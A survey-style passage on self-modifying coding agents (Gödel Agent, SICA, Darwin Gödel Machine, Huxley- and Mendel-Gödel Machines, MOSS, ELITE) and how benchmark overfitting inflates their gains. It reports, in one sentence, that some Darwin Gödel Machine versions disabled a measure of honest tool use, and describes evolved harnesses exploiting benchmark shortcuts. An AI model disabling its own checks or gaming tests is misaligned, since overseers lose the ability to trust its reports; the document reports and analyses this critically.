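π is the code that solves tasks, I is the code that improves it, r is the latest score, and g is the goal in the prompt. At the start, the model can take four main actions: read its own code, score the solver on practice questions, replace part of the code, and call the improver again. Each new call runs whatever code the previous one left behind.

In the main experiments with Gödel Agent, GPT-4o rewrote the code and the weaker GPT-3.5 answered the questions. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, the final program scored 64.2%, compared with 28.0% for a plain instruction to reason step by step. Meta Agent Search, in which a fixed meta agent designs other agents but does none of the tasks, scored 53.4%. On graduate-level science questions, Gödel Agent and Meta Agent Search scored about the same, at 34.9% and 34.6%. A run of 30 rounds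 cost about $15.

The winning MGSM program prompts GPT-3.5 for five worked solutions and returns the most common answer. People had already invented this method, and a hand-written version scored only 28.2% in the same comparison. Much of the gain therefore probably came from details such as the prompt's wording, or from differences in set-up, since the comparison scores came from an earlier paper.

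When Yin and colleagues lifted the restrictions on what the agent could do, its MGSM score rose to 90.6%, mainly because it began passing questions to stronger models such as GPT-4o. In one run on the Game of 24, a number puzzle, the agent made six unsuccessful changes to its prompts and then replaced them with an ordinary search program, which solved every puzzle. Both are sensible ways to raise a score, but neither improves the performance of GPT-3.5 itself.

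The agent's score dropped temporarily in 92 of 100 trial runs on MGSM, and 14 runs ended with a worse program than they started with. Four runs stopped permanently, typically because the agent had broken the code it used to improve itself. An agent can avoid this failure by editing a separate copy of its code.

### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) applied the idea to a full coding agent, SICA, which edits its own repository. After each round, the system tests the newest version and stores the result. The best version so far then reads the stored results, proposes an improvement and writes the next version.

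"Best" depends on speed and cost as well as on correct answers:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

If the agent is still working after 300 seconds, the system stops it and halves U. An agent that solves a problem in 150 seconds for $2 scores U = 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.825. An agent that fails after 60 seconds for $1 scores 0.425. If an agent has the right fix in place but reaches the time limit after spending $5, it scores (0.5 + 0.125)/2 ≈ 0.31, which is less than the quick failure.

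A run of 15 rounds, mainly using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cost about $7,000. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the score started at 17% and peaked at 53% in round 14. It was 38% in round 4, 27% in round 8, 47% in round 9 and 27% again in round 13. A bad round wasted money but did little lasting damage, because the next version started from the best earlier version.

The agent's first version could change a file only by overwriting all of it, but the agent soon wrote tools that edit part of a file. In round 9 it added a tool that finds where a Python name is defined. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the five-minute limit probably lowered the starting score, and that much of the early gain came from faster editing. Speed counts for less in ordinary SWE-bench scoring, so the rise from 17% to 53% overstates the agent's improvement at fixing bugs.

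A better harness helps most when the old harness was the main obstacle. In a separate run on mathematics and science questions, the agent barely improved. It often just passed the question to a reasoning model, o3-mini, which scored 87% and 79% on the two tests by itself, while the starting agent averaged 76% across them. Some of the added components may have interrupted the model's reasoning.

SICA also had difficulty generating new kinds of improvement. Its first ideas, such as caching open files, influenced many of the later ones, and a run that began with poor ideas tended to continue with variations on them.

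### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which appeared at about the same time, can go back to any version it has stored instead of always building on the best. Zhang and colleagues ran it for 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, with one new agent per round:

1. The system draws a parent from the archive, its collection of stored agents. The draw favours high scores and agents with few children.
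2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code, the log of a task it failed, its patch, and the hidden tests with their results. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
3. The parent, powered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carries out the request in its own code. The result is a child agent.
4. The child goes through the staged tests on 10, 60 and 200 tasks. To reach the last stage, it must score above 40% on the 60 tasks and rank among the top two in the archive.
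5. The system stores the child if it compiles and can still edit code, whatever its score.

In step 2, a separate model that never changes proposes the modifications, and the agent rewrites itself only by implementing them. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 for this role because it reasoned better than the other models available, and they see no fundamental obstacle to letting the agent diagnose itself.

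Showing o1 the hidden tests was risky, because it could have proposed changes that supplied the answers. Zhang and colleagues prompted it to propose improvements that would work on any repository, and they found no memorised answers when they inspected the logs and code. A subtler bias towards the test projects is harder to rule out, because all 200 tasks come from three projects and about three-quarters come from Django.

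### Choosing the parent

The draw in step 1 uses a weight for each agent i with score αᵢ and nᵢ working children:

sᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5)))

wᵢ = sᵢ / (1 + nᵢ)

pᵢ = wᵢ / (sum of all the weights)

The first formula turns the score into a number between 0 and 1 that rises steeply around a score of 50%. The second divides this number by one more than the number of children, counting only those that can still edit code. The third turns the weights into probabilities. With three made-up agents:

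| Agent | Score α | Working children n | s | w | Probability p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 4 | 0.047 | 0.009 | 2% |
| Newcomer | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 67% |
| Leader | 50% | 3 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 31% |

The newcomer is twice as likely as the leader to be chosen as the parent, because the leader has already had three chances to produce a better agent. Before the leader had any children, its probability of being chosen would have been 64%. The original agent still has a small chance of being chosen, so no line of development is ever ruled out completely.

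The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored below their own parents. Always building on the top scorer would probably have excluded them. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, also reports that features behind later breakthroughs came from weaker ancestors. An agent's own score only roughly predicts how good its descendants will be, and later systems try to estimate that directly.

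### What it built

Six edits led from the starting agent to the best one on SWE-bench:

- If a patch is empty or changes only test files, the agent tries again.
- The viewing tool can show a chosen range of lines instead of the whole file.
- The editing tool can replace one piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file.
- When a conversation grows too long for the model, the harness summarises the older part.
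- The agent produces up to three patches, tests them, and has a model choose the best.
- Later attempts can see the earlier patches and their test results, and the model chooses only when patches tie for the best score.

The new editing tool would have prevented the accident with the two `timeout = 30` lines, because it returns an error and leaves the file unchanged if the old text occurs more than once.

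These edits raised the score from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Lucky runs on the small set probably explain part of the difference.

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, while testing one on 60 Polyglot tasks with the cheaper o3-mini cost about $5.

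### What happens without the parts

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with different parts of the system removed:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the top scorer, as SICA does | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, builds on the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

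Without an archive of earlier versions, the agent barely improved, because one bad edit made every later edit harder. Simply returning to the top-scoring version still recovered more than half of the gain.

The third row, in which the starting agent made every edit, matters more for self-modification. The system still improved, but it ended 11 points lower on SWE-bench than the full system, and only 32.5% of its new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3%. This suggests that better coding agents also make better changes to coding agents, which is the assumption behind the design.

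The size of the full system's advantage is uncertain. On Polyglot, the 10-point gap is only five tasks. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result looks repeatable, but Zhang and colleagues report no standard deviation for the reduced versions. The fixed editor was also the weakest agent in the experiment and could change a file only by rewriting all of it. A fixed editor with good tools might have done as well as one that kept changing, so the comparison is stronger evidence for the value of a good editor than for the value of one that improves itself.

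### Ordinary engineering from a weak start

On SWE-bench, two weeks of automatic search by the Darwin Gödel Machine roughly caught up with existing human work. OpenHands, a human-built open-source agent, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same Claude model. This supports the sceptical view that the system started with a bad agent and added features any experienced developer would have suggested. On Polyglot, however, the evolved agent clearly beat Aider, whose developers had been testing it on that benchmark.

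Newer models have also made some of this engineering less valuable. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tiny mini-SWE-agent solves 70.6% of SWE-bench Verified. GEA, a later system that evolves agent code, solves 71.0%, according to the survey by Zhou and colleagues. Differences between scores from different years mostly reflect better models, so the size of the original jump is weak evidence of what self-modification would add today.

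Zhang and colleagues tested whether the new features were useful elsewhere by moving the finished agents to other models and benchmarks.

| Evolved on | Moved to | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
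| Polyglot, o3-mini | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The third row is good evidence against simple overfitting, because an agent that had evolved only on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent that had evolved there. Zhang and colleagues cite the last two rows as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but those rows hardly support that. Both Claude models gained only about one point from the Polyglot agent's features, so those features mostly made up for weaknesses of o3-mini.

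The transfer tests also don't check whether the gain came from extra attempts, which help almost any agent. The final agent can try a task three times, but none of the reduced versions gave the starting agent three attempts and a way to choose among them, so it isn't known how much of the 30-point gain that would have produced. In the later rerun by Ren, Rong and colleagues, which started from a much stronger agent, the gains on the guiding tasks did not carry over to other tasks at all.

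### Separating better code from extra attempts and shortcuts

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, devised a way to measure these effects. They compare the original harness H₀ and the evolved harness Ĥ with two more versions. H₀⁺ is the original with as much computation as the evolved harness uses, for example by letting it try each task several times. Ĥ⁻ is the evolved harness without the shortcuts that an analysis agent and a human reviewer found in it. With S for the score, the total gain splits into three parts:

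extra computation = S(H₀⁺) − S(H₀)

overfitting = S(Ĥ) − S(Ĥ⁻)

remainder = S(Ĥ⁻) − S(H₀⁺)

One small model gained 27.1 points on SWE-bench Verified. About 6 points came from extra computation and another 6 from overfitting. The remaining 15 may be real improvement, but the true figure could be lower because the reviewers may have missed some shortcuts.

Across 21 combinations of model, benchmark and method that showed a clear gain, overfitting explained an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation 14%. The most extreme cases were in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. For two very small models, the evolved harness solved every search task without calling the model. One of these harnesses was a 503-line program with a built-in list of the usual locations of 47 kinds of object.

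SWE-bench had fewer shortcuts to exploit, and the remaining gain there was usually large. But in two of the five SWE-bench cases with a clear gain, the evolved harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks. In most experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote harnesses for weaker models. When Opus edited its own harness, its SWE-bench score did not change, and its 48.6-point gain on a mathematics test came entirely from overfitting.

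Another way to check whether evolving a harness helps is to compare it with repeated attempts that use the same computing budget. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, did this with three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Without tests to guide the agent, the original harness averaged 68.2%, evolving it for five rounds gave 67.4%, and making five attempts and letting the model choose one gave 72.3%. With tests available, the figures were 67.6%, 69.7% and 82.0%, in the same order.

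The second comparison puts harness evolution at a disadvantage. With tests available, repeated sampling can try five solutions and keep one that passes, which is impossible on a new task without an answer key. A better harness could also be reused on thousands of later tasks without further search. But that advantage depends on the improvements carrying over to new tasks, and Wang and colleagues found only limited transfer.

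Harness evolution did better in long games with unfamiliar rules and frequent feedback. It beat repeated refinement with a fixed harness by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on another set of games. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) also found gains in games, with the same frozen model both playing and rewriting the harness. Progress rose by 39.3 percentage points in BabyAI and 15.0 in MiniHack, but not at all in the much harder NetHack, where the model was too weak and rarely got useful feedback. Zhou let the model reason only while rewriting, so the improved harness may partly have made up for reasoning the model could have done during play.

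These results suggest that rewriting a harness can produce real improvements, but that raw benchmark gains exaggerate them. Improvement is most likely when the harness limits the model's performance and the feedback shows why. The quality of the feedback also limits what tests can protect against. Sakana AI reports that when the Darwin Gödel Machine had to optimise a measure of honest tool use, some versions disabled the measure instead.

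### MOSS and agents already in use

All of these systems improved themselves in a laboratory, using benchmark scores. *MOSS* describes a system that rewrites an agent people already use. It rewrites OpenClaw, an open-source assistant available through chat services such as Slack and Discord. Such an agent has a large codebase, no single score to improve, and conversations and memories that an update must preserve.

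MOSS therefore starts from particular failures:

1. It scans recent conversations for places where the agent did badly. Users can also report a bad answer. By default, a batch closes once it contains eight failures.
2. An external coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, looks for the cause and plans a fix. A separate call reviews the plan before any coding starts, and another reviews the finished code.
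3. MOSS builds the new version in a container, an isolated environment for running software. It reruns the failed tasks there several times, and the coding agent grades the results.
4. The coding agent then decides whether the problem is fixed, needs another round, or lies beyond what the model or the harness design can do.
5. If the problem is fixed and the user agrees, MOSS replaces the running version. Conversations, memories and passwords stay in separate storage.
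6. For up to 90 seconds, MOSS checks every five seconds that the new version is running properly. After three successful checks in a row it keeps the new version, and otherwise it restores the last good one.

The automatic rollback protects against crashes but not against bad answers. The checks test whether the program is running and responding, so a version that gives users wrong information would pass them. Keeping such a version out of use depends on the trials before the replacement and on the user, who can inspect the proposed changes but may not be able to judge them.

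The reported experiment used four benchmark tasks instead of failures from real users. OpenClaw, running on the model DeepSeek V3.2, had to check whether support tickets had met their deadlines or work out why orders for new stock were failing. Attempts were scored from 0 to 1, with 0.75 as a pass. Each reported score is the average of three attempts.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Support deadlines, Chinese | 0.327 | 0.533 |
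| Support deadlines, English | 0.253 | 0.545 |
| Stock orders, Chinese | 0.221 | 0.457 |
| Stock orders, English | 0.209 | 0.905 |
| Average | 0.253 | 0.610 |

The averages match the reported rise from 0.25 to 0.61. The agent had been putting several look-ups into one command, which mixed their results, so it often gave incomplete answers. The new code blocks such commands and adds a hint about handling results that cover several items. The fix took one round and added 177 lines.

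The scores rose on all four tasks, and the transcripts became more complete, so the patch probably fixed something. But the four are two tasks, each in two languages, and almost half of the total improvement comes from one of the four. After the same fix, the agent scored 0.905 on the stock task in English and 0.457 in Chinese. When two versions of one task differ that much, an average over four is very weak evidence of how much the agent would improve on others.

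MOSS also used the same four tasks to find the fault, test the patch and measure the result, so the experiment has no held-out test. The argument for MOSS is that some failures lie in code that no prompt can change, but the experiment didn't compare the patch with a simpler fix. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling the agent to make each look-up separately might have solved much of this failure. The experiment also didn't check whether the patch harmed performance on other tasks. The new rule applies to every command the agent tries to run, including commands for tasks where combining several steps was correct.

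## Choosing which version to build on

MOSS improves only the version in use. A system with an archive must also choose which stored version to edit next, and the obvious choice is the one with the best score. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) favours agents with few children, but still chooses each parent largely by its own test results.

A benchmark score measures how well an agent fixes other people's bugs, but a good parent also needs code that is easy to extend and some skill at changing agents. An agent that currently scores lower but has a clean editing tool that all its descendants can use might be a better parent than one that scores well because of many special cases that the next edit is likely to break.

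### Valuing an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, judge an agent by what grows out of it. They borrow the term "clade" from the biologist Julian Huxley. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, as mammals are. Their measure, clade metaproductivity (CMP), is

CMP(T, a) = E[ max U(a′) ], over all agents a′ in C(T_end, a)

T is the current family tree of agents, and T_end is the tree when the budget runs out. C(T_end, a) is the clade of agent a in that final tree, and U is the share of tasks an agent solves. An agent's CMP is the expected score of the best agent in its clade at the end of the search.

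Nobody can calculate this while the search is still running, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it from the tests so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tests passed in the clade / all tests run in the clade

The definition uses a maximum, but the estimate is an average, so a bad branch lowers the estimate even if another branch is excellent. HGM partly makes up for this by testing high-scoring agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average. *Beyond the Node* (2026) also criticizes the estimate for counting a remote descendant as much as a child, even though many edits may have left little of the ancestor's design in the descendant. The paper's own search method, which is for a different kind of program, gives distant descendants less weight.

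### How the sampling works

DGM tests each child as soon as it exists, in batches. HGM separates making agents from testing them, and a single test is one agent on one task. At each step it does the following:

1. It compares N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far, with the number of agents. If N^0.6 is at least as large, it makes a new agent. Otherwise it runs another test. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.
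2. To choose a parent, it draws a random number for every agent from the distribution Beta(τ(1 + passes), τ(1 + failures)), counting all tests in the agent's clade. The agent with the highest draw edits its own code to produce a child.
3. To choose an agent to test, it makes the same kind of draw but counts only the agent's own passes and failures.

Beta(x, y) is a distribution between 0 and 1 with mean x/(x + y), and it gets narrower as x and y grow. The number drawn for an agent with few tests is therefore sometimes high enough for the agent to be selected, while the number drawn for an agent with many tests is close to its real pass rate. This method, Thompson sampling, dates from 1933. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it starts at 1 and reaches 10 when a tenth of the budget is left. As τ grows, all the distributions narrow and the search concentrates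 on the agents with the highest pass rates.

Testing one task at a time also saves money. An agent that fails its first nine tasks will rarely get a tenth.

### Two agents with opposite records

Suppose agents A and B each have two working children, and every agent has taken 20 tests:

| Agent | Own tests passed | Children's tests passed | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
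| B | 8 of 20 (40%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |

If A and B were the only options, DGM's formula would pick A 73% of the time. Early in its search, HGM would draw a number for A from Beta(25, 37) and one for B from Beta(37, 25), and would pick B about 99% of the time.

In a real search, the four children would also be candidates, and either rule would probably pick one of B's children. An agent without children is the only member of its clade, so HGM rates the newest agents by their own scores, just as DGM does. The two systems differ mainly in how they rate older agents, whose descendants already have scores.

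### What the theorem assumes

Wang and colleagues prove that anyone who knew every agent's true CMP could reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine. Their version of the machine is simpler than Schmidhuber's, with these assumptions:

- Only the final agent's score matters, and nothing earns reward along the way.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it takes the test.
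- The budget is finite and known, and every self-modification costs exactly one unit of it.
- Searching for proofs is free, and the machine has complete knowledge of how agents will be scored.

The machine also chooses only between the current agent and its newest child. In this setting CMP is, by construction, the expected final score after each choice, so choosing the higher value is optimal. The hard part is knowing the true CMP, and the theorem doesn't show that a clade's pass rate estimates it well. The cost assumption is also unrealistic, since one agent that HGM produced had learned to carry out several self-modifications in a single step.

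### How well scores predict descendants

To measure the mismatch between an agent's score and its value as a parent, Wang and colleagues ran SICA, DGM and HGM to the end of their searches, then correlated each system's guiding measure with the best score among each agent's descendants. For SICA and DGM, the guiding measure is the agent's own score. The weighted columns give more weight to agents whose estimates are based on more tests.

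| System | SWE-bench Verified, weighted | SWE-bench Verified, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| DGM | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| HGM | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

An agent's own score predicts its descendants' success, but only weakly. HGM's estimate did better in every column, though its lead on SWE-bench is small when all agents count equally. The researchers removed the agent's own tests from HGM's estimate, along with the whole branch that contained the best descendant, so that the estimate would not include the result it was meant to predict. This version of the estimate can only be calculated for agents with at least two children, so the comparison leaves out new agents, for which a prediction would be most useful.

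### What HGM achieved

HGM, DGM and SICA all started from the same agent and had a budget of 800 tests. The starting agent solved 40.0% of 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, while HGM's best agent solved 56.7%, DGM's 53.3% and SICA's 50.0%. On Polyglot, the starting agent scored 20.3%, and the best agents scored 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%, respectively. HGM's lead over DGM was about two tasks on each benchmark, well within sampling error. SICA's run on SWE-bench broke down after 360 tests.

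The savings in computing time are much larger. HGM used 517 CPU-hours on SWE-bench, compared with DGM's 1,231, and 347 on Polyglot, compared with 2,385. But HGM also starts a new job whenever a processor is free, so better choices of parent explain only part of the savings.

In a longer search, with 8,000 tests on all 500 Verified tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the final agent on 207 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a related set, that were not used in the search. It solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent, and this gain of 11 tasks suggests that the agent did improve. SWE-agent, which was designed by people, solved 39.6% with the same model. The claim that the final agent matches the best human designs is based on a separate comparison between agents running on different models. The final agent solved 48.8% of these tasks with GPT-5,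 one task more than the best leaderboard entry, which solved 48.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

### Giving the editor more evidence

A good choice of parent still leaves open what to change. DGM and HGM usually base each edit on the record of one failed task, although their archives hold hundreds of records. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept HGM's method of choosing parents and added two ways of using those records. Their system, MGM, picks at random among three kinds of edit, depending on which records are available:

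- Clonal mutation uses one failure, as before. If an agent missed the second faulty line in Django, the cause could be its search tool, its testing habits or bad luck.
- Reaction-norm mutation compares the same agent's records on different tasks. If the agent also missed a duplicate in another project, the likely weakness is that it never looks for copies.
- Cross-lineage hybridization compares two agents from different lineages on the same task. If the other agent solved the Django task after searching the file for similar lines, that step is a good candidate to adopt. The failing agent writes its own version and copies no code.

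The comparisons use existing records, so they need no extra tests. MGM tests agents more often on tasks that some agent has already failed, so that lineages have tasks in common.

Liu and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple model. Suppose a task depends on four parts of the harness, one of which is broken. An editor that sees one failure and picks a part at random finds the broken one 25% of the time. If a second failed task shares only two of those parts, and the same fault caused both failures, the chance rises to 50%. If the failures had different causes, the comparison could point to two working parts. The researchers also ran simulations, but these assume that comparing records helps, so they cannot show that it does.

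In the real experiments, HGM and MGM each had 200 tests and 24 edits, with the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | HGM | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified subset | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot subset | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, after evolving on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, after evolving on Polyglot | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

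MGM leads by only three tasks on SWE-bench Verified and by about nine on the Polyglot subset. The agent did equally well on the full set of 225 Polyglot exercises, scoring 93.3%. On the subset, MGM scored 74.6% without the comparison between lineages, slightly below HGM, and 79.7% without the comparison across tasks. Most of the benefit therefore seems to depend on comparing lineages, but the cost of the searches limited how often Liu and colleagues could repeat them, and a single search can turn out well or badly by chance.

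The starting harness also left easy gains for some models. With it, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved only 45.0% of the SWE-bench Verified subset, a smaller share than the weaker Qwen3.6 solved. The harness was probably limiting DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and either method could fix that. The model's score rose to 70.0% with the harness evolved by HGM and 75.0% with the one evolved by MGM.

### ELITE and merging without scores

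ELITE, the method that Ren and colleagues published in November 2026, keeps a single current agent. Instead of using benchmark scores to choose among its children, it combines their best parts. Each of its ten rounds works like this:

1. A model reads the current agent's source code and a short history of earlier edits. It proposes seven improvements, each for a specific weakness.
2. The agent makes each improvement in a separate copy of itself.
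3. Scripts discard copies that don't compile or load, or that change files they shouldn't.
4. The agent reads summaries of the remaining copies, studies the full patches of one to three of them, and decides which mechanisms fit together. It rewrites those mechanisms as one consistent change to the original parent.
5. The merged version replaces the parent if it passes further checks that it runs properly.

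In one round, a copy had improved the command-line tool to report whether a command had failed, but the tool still timed out on long output. Another copy's version could read long output but didn't report failures. The tool merged from both versions returned all 100,000 lines of a test command's output along with its error code. A system that kept only one copy would have lost the other's improvement.

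Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with DGM and HGM using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each score is the average of three runs. DGM and HGM were guided only by the SWE-bench Pro tasks.

| Measure | Starting agent | ELITE | DGM | HGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | 60.0% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | 64.0% | 73.3% | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks | 64.0% | 69.3% | 62.7% | 64.7% |
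| Tests during the search | – | 0 | 810 | 800 |
| Duration | – | 4.9 hours | 43.2 hours | 15.7 hours |
| Approximate cost of model calls | – | $8 | $45 | $30 |

ELITE finished 8.8 times faster than DGM and 3.2 times faster than HGM. These ratios depend on the set-up, since DGM made its edits one at a time while ELITE made up to seven at once. Cost is a fairer measure, and ELITE was still much cheaper.

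The checks on whether the program runs are essential. Without them, ELITE scored 59.4% on Pro, 51.3% on Verified and 45.3% on Polyglot, so its agents were no better than the starting agent on Pro and much worse on the other two. A broken version that becomes the parent passes its faults on to every later round. The checks don't have to be very accurate to be useful. In one run they rejected seven of 48 copies, six of them wrongly.

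### How much the comparison shows

The scores on SWE-bench Pro are too close to rank the three systems, and those of DGM and HGM are probably inflated because the same tasks guided their searches. ELITE's designers may also have tuned it to the benchmarks, though more mildly. They tried making three, five, seven or nine copies per round and use seven, which has the best average across the same three benchmarks.

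ELITE's ten-point lead over DGM on SWE-bench Verified is five tasks out of 50. The three runs of each method gave similar results, but they all used the same tasks, half from Django and half from the documentation tool Sphinx, so they don't show how the agents would do on other projects. ELITE again came first on both transfer benchmarks with a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus. It scored 56.7% on Verified, against 54.0% for each rival, and 61.3% on Polyglot, against 50.0% and 58.0%. An advantage in transfer is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain. Several of HGM's developers also worked on ELITE, so HGM is less likely to have been set up badly.

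All three methods look better because they start from a weak agent, which has the same crude editing tool as in DGM's original experiment. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined most closely, the first accepted update raised the Pro score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the other four added five points in total. Six of the seven copies in that first successful round scored between 76.7% and 83.3% without being merged. Almost any of them would have been good enough, so merging and careful selection could add little at that stage.

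A run that started from mini-swe-agent with Claude Opus 5.5 is therefore a better test. ELITE raised the agent's scores from 71.7% to 83.3% on Pro, from 70.0% to 78.0% on Verified, and from 72.0% to 78.0% on Polyglot. The improvement on all three benchmarks is encouraging, but gains of seven, four and three tasks in a single run are too small to be conclusive.

### Selecting on the same tasks again and again

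Ren and colleagues also tried a version of ELITE that tested all seven copies on 30 Pro tasks in every round and kept the best one. Its score on Pro rose to 91.7%, but its scores on Verified (70.0%) and Polyglot (62.0%) were lower than those of the version that ran no tests. This was a single run, but one would expect repeated selection on one set of tasks to have this effect.

Luck alone can produce an apparent gain. If a system tests ten new agents on 60 tasks, and each has the same true success rate as its parent, 60%, the standard error of each score is about 6.3 points. With independent errors, the best of the ten will score on average about 1.54 standard errors above 60%, or roughly 70%. The system then keeps that agent and records a ten-point improvement, although the agent is no better than its parent.

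Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, distinguish this luck from another problem. Standard statistical corrections can account for picking the best of several candidates over many rounds, but they assume that the candidates don't depend on the test set. Here, each new candidate is a response to earlier results on that set, so the search gradually adapts to those particular tasks.

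Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the combined effect. Their models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems, and kept a rewrite if it scored better. With 16 test items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points higher. In an additional analysis, the gap was about 7 points with 64 items, which is close to the 60 tasks common in research on coding agents. When the models started from instructions that were already good and used 16 items, scores rose by 12.5 points on one task and 14.1 on another, while held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first and did not change on the second. Hu and Tang did not test coding agents, so the exact figures may not apply to them.

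One remedy is to demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, reveals only whether a change was accepted, not its score, and raises the standard for acceptance as the search goes on. They tested it over 30 runs on programs that classify forest types, with 2,000 test examples. Always keeping the best candidate led to 75 accepted changes that were useless or harmful, about a fifth of the total. REUSE accepted no such changes, and its final programs were just as good.

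REUSE would be impractical with 60 coding tasks. The formula would require the first change to solve at least eight more tasks without failing any that were solved before, assuming one candidate per round and a 5% limit on the risk of any false acceptance, with half of that 5% set aside for measuring the size of the gains. By round 20, after three accepted changes, it would require 29 more. Hu and Tang also found that stricter acceptance rules did no better over whole runs than keeping the best scorer. Even without a stricter rule, an agent that won partly by luck may be hard for the next change to beat because its score is inflated.

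Another remedy is to choose versions on tasks that the editor never sees. In *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026), an agent selected on its own training tasks scored 100% on them and 66.7% on new ones. Selecting on separate tasks gave 67.3% on new ones, so in this case overfitting inflated the training score but barely lowered performance on new tasks. However, Ding and colleagues found that choosing the harness on a validation set did not reliably prevent overfitting. If a benchmark generates all its tasks by the same method, a shortcut that exploits the method will work on the held-out tasks too.

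*RRSI* (2026) instead limits both the proposed edits and the selection. Its harnesses did better on unseen tasks than those from unrestricted evolution, and they cost less to run. The benchmark can also change as the agents improve. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), agents that write computer-checked proofs started at 12.7% on a held-out test. The top two agents reached 32.0% and 26.6% with a fixed set of 76 practice problems, while the best agent reached 45.1% with problems that grew harder. Later edits on the fixed set had mostly preserved solutions to the same problems. But the researchers used the held-out test to identify the strongest agent in the run with harder problems, so some of its lead may again be luck.

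The final measurement needs a held-out test, whatever the selection method. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last versions on 64 held-out items removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred unused items, several times the 60 tasks used to compare most of these systems.

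## Rewriting the procedure that makes the rewrites

More test items make it easier to tell which version is better, but they don't improve the changes that an editor proposes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one model follows a fixed prompt to read the log of a failed task and suggest an improvement. If reading one log at a time is a poor way to find weaknesses, the agents can't correct it, however good they become at coding. The Mendel Gödel Machine compares several logs instead, but people had to design that change.

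Adding a second program to improve the procedure for proposing changes still leaves a fixed part, because people would have to write that program and improving it would take a third. The usual solution is a single program that contains both the part that does tasks and the part that writes changes, and that can edit either. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design of this kind, and Gödel Agent is a practical implementation. The scores reported for Gödel Agent measure its task-solving program, so they don't show whether its improver got better at making improvements.

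### EURISKO's rules about rules

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes an early program that could change its own procedure for making changes, without a language model. The program was made of heuristics, or rules of thumb, for discovering useful concepts in fields such as mathematics, chip design and games. It stored every concept as a record with labelled slots, including a "Worth" between 0 and 1,000, and the heuristics examined and changed these records. Each heuristic was also a record, so heuristics could change other heuristics without a separate level of rules about rules.

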